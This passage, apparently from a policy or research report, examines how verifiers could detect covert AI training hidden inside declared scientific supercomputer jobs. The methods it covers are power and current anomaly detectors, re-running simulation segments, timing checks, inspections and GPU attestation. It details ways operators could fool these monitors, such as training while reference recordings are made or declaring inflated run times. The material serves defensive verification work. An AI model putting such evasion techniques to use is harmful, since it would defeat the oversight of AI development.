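All these checks assume that the centre is honest. If its managers or its government want the training to happen, the centre becomes the operator in the sense used earlier, and the people who approve projects, keep the logs and examine jobs have a reason to hide the training. Heim and colleagues raise a similar problem with AI companies that own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud provider, and argue that such a company should not be able to escape the rules by classing its computing as internal use.

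A complicit centre also has far more computing time than any tenant. Frontier could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 days if it did nothing else, but its users would notice the closure. Training on 10% of its capacity would take about 200 days, and users might see only slightly longer queues.

Outside reviewers don't see all of a machine's time either. INCITE allocates at most 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, and the rest goes through other routes, including one at the discretion of each centre's director. *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts EuroHPC JU's share at 35% to 50%, depending on the machine, and the countries and centres that host the machines allocate the rest. A verifier who examined only the awards EuroHPC reviewed would therefore miss at least half of the computing time.

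Scientific openness still makes a conspiracy harder at a civilian centre. Hundreds of outside researchers use the machine and know roughly how fast their codes run on it. Visiting scientists and support staff may talk, and a project that used millions of node-hours but produced no papers would look odd. A verifier could compare the centre's declared projects with the papers that acknowledge its machines, though papers can appear a year or more after the computing is done.

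Much of this protection disappears on classified machines. OLCF bans classified information and weapons design from its systems, and the United States simulates nuclear weapons on separate supercomputers at its weapons laboratories. These machines have no public awards, and few outsiders use them. A state that wanted to hide training there could cite military secrecy to refuse access to code, data and staff. The verifier would then have to rely on instruments it controls, such as a power meter outside the building, and on whatever limits the state had agreed to beforehand.

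## Declarations that can be checked against measurements

A declaration is useful even to a verifier who suspects that it is false. The verifier can check whether a sensor's readings match the program that the operator or tenant named, which is a narrower question than whether the readings look like training. To make the declaration, an evader also has to choose the code and its input before the run starts.

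Scher and Thiergart base a method on this idea. An inspector gets temporary access to a data centre's code, watches the centre run its usual permitted work, and records power draw, network activity and similar readings. After that, the inspector needs to see the code again only if new readings stop matching the recorded ones or the work changes significantly. Scher and Thiergart think this would be harder to fool than a classifier built elsewhere, because the examples come from the monitored machines.

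### What a scientific user could declare

Supercomputer centres already collect much of what a declaration would contain. According to *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction*, Perlmutter's scheduler, Slurm, logs each job's user, name, account, scientific field, program, requested hardware and time limit. The centre separately records how busy each GPU's 64-bit units, matrix units and memory are. The study did not have the users' input files, although input size largely determines what a VASP job needs.

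| Declared field | Where it could come from | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and version | Program name in the scheduler's log; loaded software | Balance of arithmetic and memory traffic |
| Inputs | The user's files | Memory use and time per step |
| Problem size, in atoms or cells | Input file | Memory use; energy per step |
| Number of steps | Input file; the code's own log | Number and timing of saved results |
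| Numerical precision | Build settings | Activity of the 64-bit and matrix units |
| Expected run time | A short test run | Start and end times |
| Memory | A short test run | Memory in use on each card |
| Communication | Number of nodes; the code's design | Traffic between nodes |
| Output volume | Input file | Growth of stored files; traffic leaving the site |

Some existing records are poor substitutes for these fields. Slurm stops a job when it reaches its time limit, so honest users often request more time than they expect to need. The job name is whatever the user types. On Perlmutter, the memory request follows from the number of nodes and gives no information about the problem. A useful declaration would therefore need at least the problem size, the number of steps and the expected time per step. These numbers also constrain one another because the number of steps multiplied by the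 time per step must equal the run time.

Numerical precision does the most to make a power reading informative. On an A100, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that the energy used per operation varied 13.5-fold with the number format, 1.9-fold with the values being processed, and by only 4% with how far the data had to travel. A verifier who doesn't know the format has to allow for anything between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. Confirming a declaration of 16-bit arithmetic narrows this to the 1.1–2.2 picojoules mentioned earlier. This matters because the energy limit on hidden work depends on the width of the range:

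hidden operations ÷ machine's capacity ≤ [h × (r_high − r_low) + e] ÷ r_hidden

As before, h is the declared work's share of the machine's capacity, and r_high and r_low are the ends of that work's energy range. r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation can use, and e is the uncertainty in the machine's background energy divided by the machine's capacity. Confirming the format makes the first term about 17 times smaller. The benefit may be smaller for simulations limited by memory, where, according to the study, the distance that data travels should matter much more. The study did not measure 64-bit arithmetic.

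A centre can also use its records to predict a job's readings before the job runs. The Perlmutter study trained a model on past jobs and predicted the average power of new VASP jobs to within about 6% on average. The typical error was about 12% for LAMMPS and up to 27% for E3SM, an American climate model. Memory use was harder to predict for these codes, with errors of 31–51%, though the study had only a few hundred jobs from each.

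However, the most useful inputs to these predictions included the user's name and the job name. If a tenant had always run training under the name of a simulation, the model would have learned to predict the power draw of training for those jobs. The study assumed honest users, so it did not test for this.

### A molecular dynamics job from declaration to check

Suppose a materials group wants to simulate how a block of metal deforms under strain. The following figures are invented to illustrate how a verifier could use a declaration.

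The group declares a named version of LAMMPS using 64-bit arithmetic. It will simulate 8 million atoms for 20 million steps on 16 A100 cards, at 250 steps a second. It expects to use less than 1 gigabyte of memory on each card and to save the positions of all the atoms every 100,000 steps. The verifier could then make these checks:

1. Check that the numbers agree. At 250 steps a second, 20 million steps take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Three 32-bit coordinates for each of 8 million atoms take up 96 megabytes, so the 200 saved snapshots should total about 19 gigabytes.
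2. Compare memory use. Each card holds 500,000 atoms, which need about half a gigabyte if each atom takes a kilobyte. Training a model with 7 billion weights would add about 7 gigabytes per card, at 16 bytes per weight.
3. Look at the arithmetic units. The 64-bit units should be busy and the matrix units idle.
4. Time the snapshots. A new one should appear every 400 seconds. If the group gave a quarter of the machine's time to training, the gap would grow to 533 seconds and the job would take nearly 30 hours.
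5. Compare the power draw with that of similar jobs. If the records predict 150 watts per card with a typical error of 12%, then 160 watts is unremarkable, but 250 watts needs an explanation.
6. Open some of the snapshots and confirm that they contain a plausible block of metal.

The declared speed is the weakest point. If the group had declared 188 steps a second instead of 250, the snapshots would arrive on time even if a quarter of the machine's time went to training. The memory and arithmetic readings could still expose a hidden training job, because the centre collects them. But an operator could forge both readings, so the verifier would have to re-run the code to measure its real speed.

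### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two main goals: confirming that declared uses of computing comply with the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. For declared work, the verifier has to establish that the description is accurate and that the work is allowed. For undeclared work, the verifier has to rule out both other activity on known clusters and hidden clusters.

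Real simulation breaks no training rule, so when the claimed activity is science, the verifier mainly has to check that the declaration is accurate and that nothing else large is running on the same machines. Hidden clusters are a separate problem, since they need no cover workload. The first check addresses false labels, and the second is needed because interleaving training with a real simulation can leave the declaration accurate in every detail but incomplete. In the metal example, the contents of the snapshots help to show that the simulation ran, while their timing and the memory readings help to show whether anything ran beside it.

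An evader will choose whichever check is easier to beat, so Baker and colleagues reason that the system is about as strong as its weakest check. If a verifier catches 99% of inaccurate declarations but only 40% of incomplete ones, the overall detection rate is closer to 40%. An evader could also combine a small violation of each kind into one large violation. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin for this, such as halving the threshold for each check.

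They discuss non-AI work only briefly. Their options include moving it to ordinary processors, developing a checking method for the particular workload, or classifying it from its code or data movements. If the work is not sensitive, the verifier can inspect it directly, without measures to protect secrets. This last option suits open science well, because a climate group that plans to publish its results can show the verifier its inputs and outputs. An AI company would be reluctant to share its model weights in this way.

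One proposal from Baker and colleagues is to check for undeclared work by counting the chip-hours in which sensor readings match the expected pattern of a declared workload. The remaining hours are unexplained. They warn that an operator might fit the declared work into fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern. Their warning is about AI workloads, but a faster version of a simulation code might cause the same problem.

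### Testing the method on GPU current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests Scher and Thiergart's idea on one H200 card. A current probe took about 200,000 readings a second, for a total of 23.4 hours over 62 runs. The permitted work was a small language model generating text or reading prompts, and the card sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or concealed in one of five ways:

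- alternating it with inference
- running it on the card at the same time as inference
- making the timing of its steps irregular
- adding padding
- lowering the card's power limit

The detector learned only from permitted work:

1. Divide the recording into five-second windows and calculate 25 statistics for each, describing how the current fluctuates but not how large it is.
2. Fit an isolation forest to windows of permitted work. This is a set of 500 decision trees that split the data at random until each window is on its own. An unusual window usually needs fewer splits.
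3. Give each new window a score of 2^(−s/c), where s is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and c is the number expected for a typical window. The score rises towards 1 as a window becomes more unusual.
4. Set the threshold using separate recordings of permitted work, so that 5% of their windows exceed it.
5. Raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and end it after five in a row that do not.

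This detector flagged every window in which training and inference shared the card, and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other forms of concealment. It also detected all 188 training bursts that alternated with inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. Kimpson counted 47 of these bursts as detected because an alarm was already on when they began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

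The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the card was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. The detector raised no false alarms during those 29 minutes of inference, though with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour.

A classifier that had also learned from examples of training on the same card did nearly as well. It caught all the bursts too, but detected only 76% of windows in one run with irregular timing and raised three false alarms in the 29 minutes of inference. The main advantage of Kimpson's detector is that a verifier does not have to anticipate how an operator will disguise training.

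The operators in these tests did not adapt their disguises to the detector. The study also left out LoRA diluted with decoy inference, which was the hardest disguise to detect in earlier experiments. The margin was also small, with permitted windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work scoring between 0.66 and 0.71. An operator who could repeatedly test a disguise against the detector might close that gap.

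### How reference recordings fail

The detector depends on its reference recordings, and Kimpson found that these can fail in two ways, one of which produces constant alarms. When the reference contained only text generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the card was idle. When the reference left out prompt reading, which is a permitted task, the detector flagged every window of it. The verifier would soon realise that the reference was incomplete.

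The other failure produces no alarms. The reference has two parts, one containing the examples of permitted work that the detector learns from and another that sets the threshold. Kimpson built a reference with idle recordings in the second part but not the first. The detector had no examples of idling to learn from, so it scored those recordings as highly unusual, which raised the threshold from 0.63 to 0.79. It then missed all 188 bursts of training and raised no alarms on permitted work. Nobody had cheated, but the verifier would have seen no alarms and assumed that all was well.

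An operator can cause the same failure deliberately by training while the verifier records the reference. The threshold is the score that 5% of the threshold recordings exceed, so it rises to the level of training once training makes up slightly more than 5% of them. About a minute and a half of training in roughly half an hour of these recordings was enough to hide one of the runs in which training shared the card with inference. If the operator trains during the other part of the reference, the detector treats training as permitted. When training made up 7% of that part, the detector missed ordinary fine-tuning completely but still caught LoRA.

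A verifier can test for silent failure by running some known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This test exposed the accidental failure, because the blinded detector flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, down from 100%. It missed the deliberate one, because undisguised training still set off the alarm even though training that shared the card passed unnoticed. Kimpson concludes that the test has to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about. At a scientific centre, that would mean running a small training job alongside the declared simulation rather than on an otherwise idle card.

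### Applying the method to simulations

The permitted work in Kimpson's study included no simulations, but the study tested matrix multiplications, memory-intensive routines and artificial periodic loads as undeclared non-AI work. The detector was in alarm for 99.8% of the 57 minutes of that work. The alarms were correct because the work was undeclared, but the detector's scores could not be used to distinguish non-AI work from training.

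An alarm therefore means only that something undeclared was running. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions rather than directly to an accusation. A scientist who changes a setting and forgets to declare it could set off the same alarm as someone training a model. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, and using more intrusive checks or penalties only if doubts remain.

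The method does not require the permitted work to be AI, and it might work well for a simulation that repeats the same loop for days. But many simulations change as they run. A program with an adaptive mesh divides space into smaller cells wherever fine detail appears, such as around a developing storm. It might start with one million cells and end with four million, using more memory and taking longer on each step. A reference recorded in the first hour could then cause constant alarms by the tenth hour.

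Rare events in a steady simulation cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a climate model spends two minutes saving its full state every six hours. A half-hour recording has only about a 9% chance of including any part of a save, and if the reference misses it, the detector will probably raise a false alarm four times a day. But if a full save falls within the half hour that sets the threshold, it makes up almost 7% of that recording, and an honest recording could then raise the threshold enough to hide training unless the detector has also learned what saving looks like. The recordings for each part of the reference should therefore cover every phase of the program.

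A verifier could deal with changing simulations in several ways. A weather centre that runs the same model several times a day could record complete runs and compare later ones with them. A group with a longer project could declare its stages in advance and record each one. For an adaptive mesh, the verifier could base the expected memory use and time per step on the number of cells, which the code can write to its output. But each method would widen the range of behaviour the reference covers, which might leave more room for hidden training. An experiment could measure this by recording an adaptive code with and without training on the same card.

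References would also need renewing. In Kimpson's study, text generation remained recognisable over five days when the reference included recordings from several of those days. References made from only four minutes of one run flagged 29% of text generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. No one has tested whether a reference lasts for months, so for now it would be sensible to make a new one after any change to the code, the GPU's driver software, the type of card or the number of nodes, and whenever a project moves to a very different kind of input.

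Recording a reference for every job would be impractical at a busy centre. The VASP jobs in the Perlmutter data came from 128 users in 15 scientific fields, and most took less than an hour, so the reference could take as long as the job itself. However, small jobs can hide little training. All 32,322 of those jobs together used about 5,480 node-hours, with four A100 cards in each node. If every job had been training at 40% utilisation, the total would have been just under 10^22 operations. That is about a thousandth of the European threshold and roughly the level at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring. A verifier enforcing the European rule could therefore require references only for the largest projects and keep a running total of everyone else's computing.

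### Who supervises the recording

If the suspected evader is a tenant, the computing centre's staff can make the reference recordings, installing the code themselves and choosing when to record. If the operator is the suspect, it controls the software on the card during the recording, and the current probe cannot show whether the recording is free of training. Kimpson compares this to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors may check a warhead against a template and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

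Whoever supervises the recording also has to see the code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the task to a neutral party, or to inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country. They acknowledge that inspectors might still struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running. Attestation could help them do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that monitoring from outside a data centre would provide only some clues. Its commentary calls for combining measures such as tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and in-person inspections to get reasonable assurance.

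The verifier could also record the reference on its own hardware, an option that Baker and colleagues include. This would prevent the operator from running training during the recording, but it works only if the verifier's readings match those from the operator's chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* provides some evidence that they might. It repeated its energy measurements on three more A100 cards and found that they agreed to within 2–3%. Kimpson's detector uses finer patterns in the current, and nobody has yet tested whether those transfer between cards as well.

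Scientific software is easier to check in this way than commercial AI because the source code of LAMMPS and many other simulation programs is public. A verifier can build the declared version and record it running a standard problem without asking the operator for anything secret. If the code is private, or a weapons laboratory refuses to reveal its inputs, the verifier would need to supervise the recording at the site, preferably over several days and at times the operator could not predict.

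## Spot checks by rerunning part of the simulation

Sensor readings can show that a job behaves like the declared simulation. Rerunning part of the job on trusted hardware (re-execution) tests more directly whether the simulation took place. Long simulations routinely save their states, which provide much of the evidence needed for this test.

Rerunning the whole job would cost as much as the original, so the verifier reruns a random sample:

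1. The user declares the code, its settings and the starting state.
2. The program saves its full state at regular intervals. For each saved state, the user sends the verifier a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Nobody can practically make a different file with the same hash, so the user can't change the state later without the verifier noticing.
3. Once all the hashes have arrived, the verifier picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch between one saved state and the next.
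4. The user hands over the states at both ends of each chosen segment.
5. Trusted hardware loads the first state, runs the declared code up to the time of the second, and compares the two results.

The order matters. A user who knew the chosen segments in advance could simulate only those and invent the rest.

Baker and colleagues propose this method for physics simulations. For a program that analyses many separate items, such as possible drug designs, they suggest rerunning it on a random sample of the items.

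The saved states have to be complete for the verifier to restart the simulation accurately. In the earlier example of a metal block, each snapshot held only the positions of 8 million atoms, as 32-bit numbers. The verifier would also need the velocities. Storing positions and velocities at 64 bits takes 384 megabytes per state, so 200 saved states would fill about 77 gigabytes instead of 19.

### From checking training to checking simulations

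The method comes from research on how to prove that training happened. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to let the owner of a model prove that they had trained it. The owner saves the weights every k steps and records which data the program used. The verifier reruns k steps from one saved set of weights and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the next one:

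‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

Here W is the recorded set of weights, W′ is the verifier's own result, and δ is a tolerance set beforehand to allow for differences between chips. In each pass through the data, Jia and colleagues rerun the segments in which the weights changed most, rather than choosing purely at random, because they expect a forger's errors to be easiest to see there. Other researchers later found ways to forge records that passed this check.

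Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to rules on AI training. Chips would save copies of a network's weights at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained each copy. The verifier would then rerun parts of the record on a cluster that both sides trusted. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a network or doing exempt work such as climate modelling, which often runs on the same chips. Until someone found one, some chips would have to go without the logging. Rerunning simulations could narrow this gap in the logging, since the owner of an exempt chip would have to show a simulation that the verifier could reproduce.

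Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, reduced the computing needed for verification by running lightweight tests on every segment and rerunning only a few segments. Their methods added as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for the original training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records hashes of intermediate results and later reruns selected blocks inside a protected area of a processor.

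In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system that works much like the five steps above, for customers who pay someone else to train a model. They first ran the same training on different GPUs to learn how much honest results differ. Their tolerance applies to the whole spread of differences, since a single average could hide a large error in a few numbers. The system caught every attack they tried and added 14.3% overhead to training. With the training settings fixed, it wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest segments.

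All of these systems check AI training. A verifier checking a simulation has a different problem, because the evader has trained a model and must fake a record of a simulation that never ran. Some defences don't work for simulations, such as Choi and colleagues' test of whether a network remembers the data it has just seen, which has no equivalent for an ocean model. Baker and colleagues list several defences that do apply to non-AI programs, including proof of when the program produced each value and tests of whether a changed input has the expected effect.

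### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round the result of every calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, because it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results depends partly on the chip's design. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that users can force one type of GPU to repeat its results exactly, but the same controls do not make two different types produce identical results.

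In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, these tiny differences grow roughly exponentially until they are as large as ordinary changes in the weather:

difference after time t ≈ initial difference × 2^(t/τ)

The doubling time, τ, varies between codes, but suppose it is one simulated day. A 64-bit number has a rounding error of about one part in 10^16, which would take 53 doublings, or 53 simulated days, to become as large as the number itself. An honest rerun would therefore still agree with the original to about 15 digits after one simulated day, but would show completely different weather after two simulated months.

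The verifier can therefore compare short segments much more strictly than long ones, but short segments require more saved states. If differences between the original metal simulation and the rerun doubled every 1,000 steps, they would be as large as the atoms' positions themselves within about 53,000 steps. A 100,000-step segment would fail a strict comparison even if the simulation was genuine. The verifier could ask for a few pairs of states saved close together, at moments it chose while the job was running. It could check those short segments strictly, but would need a looser test for the steps in between.

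Some scientific codes avoid the problem when the hardware and software stay the same. According to *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025), developers of ocean and atmosphere models emphasise reproducing reference results down to the last bit. If a centre's code can do this, the verifier only has to check that the hashes match. A different type of GPU could break the exact match, as could a different number of chips, which changes how the program divides up its sums.

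Chaos can also help the verifier catch an evader who presents an old simulation as new. Every segment of the old simulation might otherwise pass, because it really did run once. Baker and colleagues suggest proving that a job's results are recent by making them depend on a value that the verifier supplies. For a climate model, that value could be a small change to the starting temperatures, like those researchers already make when they run a model many times. The weather in the new run would soon differ from that in any old one, while its long-term averages would stay much the same. The change would have to be larger than the mismatch the verifier allows when comparing results. The verifier would also need to rerun the opening segments until the new run had drifted so far from the old one that switching between them would cause a visible jump between saved states.

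### Conserved quantities and ensemble tests

When a segment is too long for a strict comparison, the verifier can still check quantities that the laws of physics constrain. The total mass of dry air in a climate model should stay almost constant. The energy of the metal block should change only by the work done in stretching it and the heat the simulation adds or removes. A program can calculate these totals from every saved state without rerunning anything, so the verifier can check the whole job.

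Checking mass and energy would catch carelessly fabricated states and many joins between pieces of different simulations. Random reruns are poor at finding such joins because only the segment containing the join is false. But passing the mass and energy check is weak evidence that the simulation ran, since many different states share the same values.

Climate scientists have a similar problem when they move a model to a new computer or change its code. The new results don't match the old ones exactly, and they need to know whether the cause is an error or the model's natural variability. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) describes ensemble consistency testing, which asks whether new results are statistically distinguishable from a control set. It works roughly like this:

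1. Run the trusted version of the model many times from slightly different starting states.
2. Measure how much the results vary between these runs.
3. Run the new version.
4. Flag it if its results fall outside the normal variation.

*HECT* (Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues, 2020) develops a test of this kind for the Community Earth System Model, a global climate model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Developers constantly revise the model's millions of lines of code, and a revision could change the simulated climate by mistake. The test uses classifiers, including decision trees and neural networks, to compare the old and new versions' detailed output across space and time. If the new output fits the pattern of the old, the revision has probably not altered the simulated climate.

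A verifier could use the same ensemble test to check that a long segment came from the declared model. Creating the control runs would take a lot of computation, but the developers of a widely used model may already have them. The test is easier to pass than a strict rerun because it accepts any output with the right statistics, including output from an old run or from a program that imitates the model well with less computation. Scientists use the test to find mistakes, and it has not yet been shown to catch deliberate fakes.

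### How many segments to check

The formula for repeated observation also applies to random checks. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the probability that k checks find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it does so only with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a false segment. The last column shows how often a job with no false segments would fail at least one check, using the upper end of Su and colleagues' rate for AI training, 0.5% per segment.

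| False share of segments | Checks for 95% detection | Chance that an honest job fails a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 14% |
| 5% | 59 | 26% |
| 1% | 299 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Almost 100% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) makes the same point about records of data entering and leaving a data centre, where 3,200 random checks would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence. For a project with 10,000 equal segments, 59 checks would repeat only 0.6% of the computing. The metal simulation has just 200 segments, so even if the verifier never picked the same one twice, it would need 51 checks, about a quarter of the job. Saving the state more often would reduce the computing needed for each check but require more storage.

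A verifier rarely needs to detect fabrication in as little as 0.1% of the segments. An operator who diverts part of a simulation's computing to training has to fabricate about the same share of its segments. On the cluster of 10,000 chips considered earlier, hidden training would need more than 10% of the computing to reach the European threshold within 18 months. About 30 checks would probably expose that, so a verifier enforcing the European rule could check large projects with fairly few reruns.

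The last column is a reason not to treat one failed check as proof. The verifier could run the failed segment again, preferably on the same type of chip as the original run. Random rounding differences would probably not cause a second failure, but an undeclared software update would. The true rate for a climate or chemistry code could be much lower than 0.5% if the code reproduces its results exactly, or much higher if the segments are too long. A computing centre could measure the rate by rerunning a few hundred segments from past projects.

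### What a correct rerun leaves open

Rerunning part of the simulation is a strong test for false labels, but by itself it can't detect interleaving, in which an operator runs the whole simulation and trains a model in the time left over. No segments are false in that case, so f is zero and every check succeeds.

By rerunning the declared work on its own hardware, the verifier can also measure how much energy that work needs, which lowers the upper limit on how much hidden work was possible. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* puts this limit at 1.16 times the machine's capacity without the measurement and about 0.34 with it, but the lower figure holds only if the verifier knows the original job's clock speed. Otherwise the limit stays near 1, because the operator could have run the job at a speed that used less energy per operation. No method for independently observing the clock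 speed is ready for use.

### Timing the rerun

The verifier can learn more by timing the rerun, since any extra time in the original is slack. In the earlier example, the operator says an ocean simulation needs 100 days on 1,000 chips. If it covers 50 simulated years and saves its state every simulated month, it has 600 segments, and each should take four hours. The verifier reruns 20 random segments on the same number and type of chips, and they take 3.6 hours each on average.

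slack = (4.0 − 3.6) hours × 600 segments × 1,000 chips = 240,000 chip-hours

That is enough for about 3.5 × 10^23 training operations if each chip runs at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second. This is far above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold and about a third of the level at which its ban starts. The test uses 72,000 chip-hours, or about 3% of what the simulation needs.

Segments take different times, so the estimate has a margin of error. If the times typically vary by 5%, an average of 20 has a margin of about 2%, and the slack is probably between 8% and 12%. More reruns would reduce this error, but not an error that affects all of them. For example, the original job may have shared a congested network or waited for a busy disk, while the rerun had both to itself. GPUs of the same model use nearly the same energy per operation, as mentioned earlier, but that doesn't mean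 they take equally long to run a job. Before accusing anyone over a gap of a few per cent, a verifier would need to know how much honest jobs vary when they run twice on the same machine.

Checking timing also takes a much larger machine than checking correctness. A small trusted cluster can rerun an ocean segment slowly and still get the right answer, if the model fits in its memory. But inspectors can learn little about the original's run time from the rerun's, because a program running on fewer chips spends a different share of its time on communication. Even the small cluster is hard to provide, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The practical choice may be to check correctness on the small cluster and time the code on the operator's own machine. But a dishonest operator would want the timed rerun to be slow, so inspectors would have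 to supervise it and make sure nothing else was running.

Inefficient code complicates the inference, because a rerun measures how long the declared code takes, including any time it wastes. This protects a scientist with a slow program, since the rerun will be just as slow as the original. But it also would not expose an operator who ran a faster version and declared the slow one. If an expert could tune the ocean code to finish each segment in 2.4 hours instead of 3.6, the verifier would have another 720,000 chip-hours to explain. An honest group that had never tuned its code would leave the same gap, and poorly tuned code is common on scientific machines.

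For the same problem in AI workloads, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier base its estimate on the efficiency users can achieve in practice, and offer technical help to honest users who fall short. For a large scientific project, a few weeks of an expert's time might settle the matter and also speed up the research.

Timing cannot reveal hidden training that shares a chip with the simulation without slowing it down. The verifier then needs other evidence, such as the memory readings or the activity of the chip's matrix units.

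### Cheaper checks

A verifier can do several useful checks without rerunning any of the simulation. The simplest is to open the stored output, because someone who trained a model under a false label and never ran a simulation would have nothing suitable to show. The verifier can also search for files that duplicate earlier work, and plot the results to see whether storms and currents develop smoothly from one saved state to the next.

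However, the verifier has no known correct result to compare the simulation with. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* calls this the "oracle" problem, and the developers of ocean models face it too. If experienced modellers can't always recognise a wrong result, an inspector is unlikely to recognise a careful fake. Stored output also doesn't show what else the machine did. The check is still worth making because it takes few resources and forces an evader to produce a convincing simulation.

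Asking the scientists to explain their results provides a check that files can't. Scientists who have spent six months on an ocean model can explain why they chose a particular resolution, which runs failed and what surprised them. People who had made up the project would struggle to do this consistently, especially in separate interviews. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but interviews are less effective when the people involved lie well.

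Interviews are much less useful when the cover is a real research group that gave up part of its computing time. Its members could answer every scientific question truthfully, and they might not know about the training if the operator ran it, though they might have noticed their jobs running more slowly than usual. The staff who schedule jobs and maintain the machine are more likely to have seen the training, so an inspector should interview them too.

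Unannounced visits let the verifier see what the machine is doing at a moment the operator did not choose. Inspectors could compare the running jobs with the declared ones, look for undeclared network connections, and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet, although the country under inspection would have to allow access. The main weakness is the delay between arriving at the gate and reaching the machine, during which the operator could stop the training. Inspectors who live at the site could avoid most of that delay.

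Inspectors learn more from a visit if they can also see what the chips did earlier. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to examine if each one had logged a copy of the weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, examining 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run that reached twice a limit of about 10^25 operations. Existing chips do not keep such logs, so inspectors today would see only what was in memory when they arrived.

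During the visit, they could still have the declared simulation save its state immediately, run for a few more minutes, and save again, which would be hard to prepare for in advance. A strict rerun from the first saved state to the second would show whether the simulation was really running at that moment, and the time between them would show how fast it was running. If it ran noticeably faster during the visit than on the days before and after, the inspectors would have good reason to ask what slowed it down on those days.

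## Attesting the code and recording cluster traffic

Reruns can show that a simulation took place and roughly how much computing it needed, but only give indirect evidence of what else the chips did. A verifier could look for hidden training more directly by having the hardware identify the software it loads, which is called attestation, or by recording the data that moves through the cluster. Both ideas come from AI and cloud security. Scientific software is hard to attest because its users can change so much of what it does.

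### How attestation works

Attestation starts with a secret key that no software can read. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at the factory. As a machine starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of software and typically combines the hashes into one fingerprint, called a measurement:

new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ next component)

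Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Changing any component changes the final measurement.

*EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI systems, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's technology, describe how a verifier checks a GPU:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, so that the operator can't answer with an old report.
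2. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements in a report and signs it.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key back to NVIDIA, which confirms that the chip is genuine.
4. The report identifies the GPU's driver and firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's list of approved measurements for those versions.
5. If every measurement matches the list, the verifier accepts that the GPU is in the expected state.

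This report doesn't identify the simulation program, so evidence of which program is running has to come from the main processor. The processor can run the program in a confidential virtual machine, which the host's software cannot read or alter. In *C8s* (2026), a design for managing such machines, the processor measures everything from the firmware to the deployed program before the operating system starts. Other designs may measure only the software needed to start the machine, so a verifier has to check what the measurement covers before relying on it.

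### What current hardware supports

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, so the older A100 cards in Perlmutter don't have it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on Blackwell systems, the GPU releases the keys for a confidential session only after these checks succeed.

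One confidential virtual machine can contain at most eight GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A simulation on 10,000 chips would therefore need at least 1,250 virtual machines, and the verifier would have to check all of them and the connections between them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 verification researchers and engineers, describes current systems as typically unsuitable for training or running the largest AI models. Large simulations might run into similar limits.

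AI inference loses little speed. NVIDIA measured a 1.0–7.5% drop in throughput on one large language model. The added work comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to the GPU and from starting each GPU routine, so it slows short routines most. A simulation that runs many short routines could lose more than 7.5%, but NVIDIA didn't test one.

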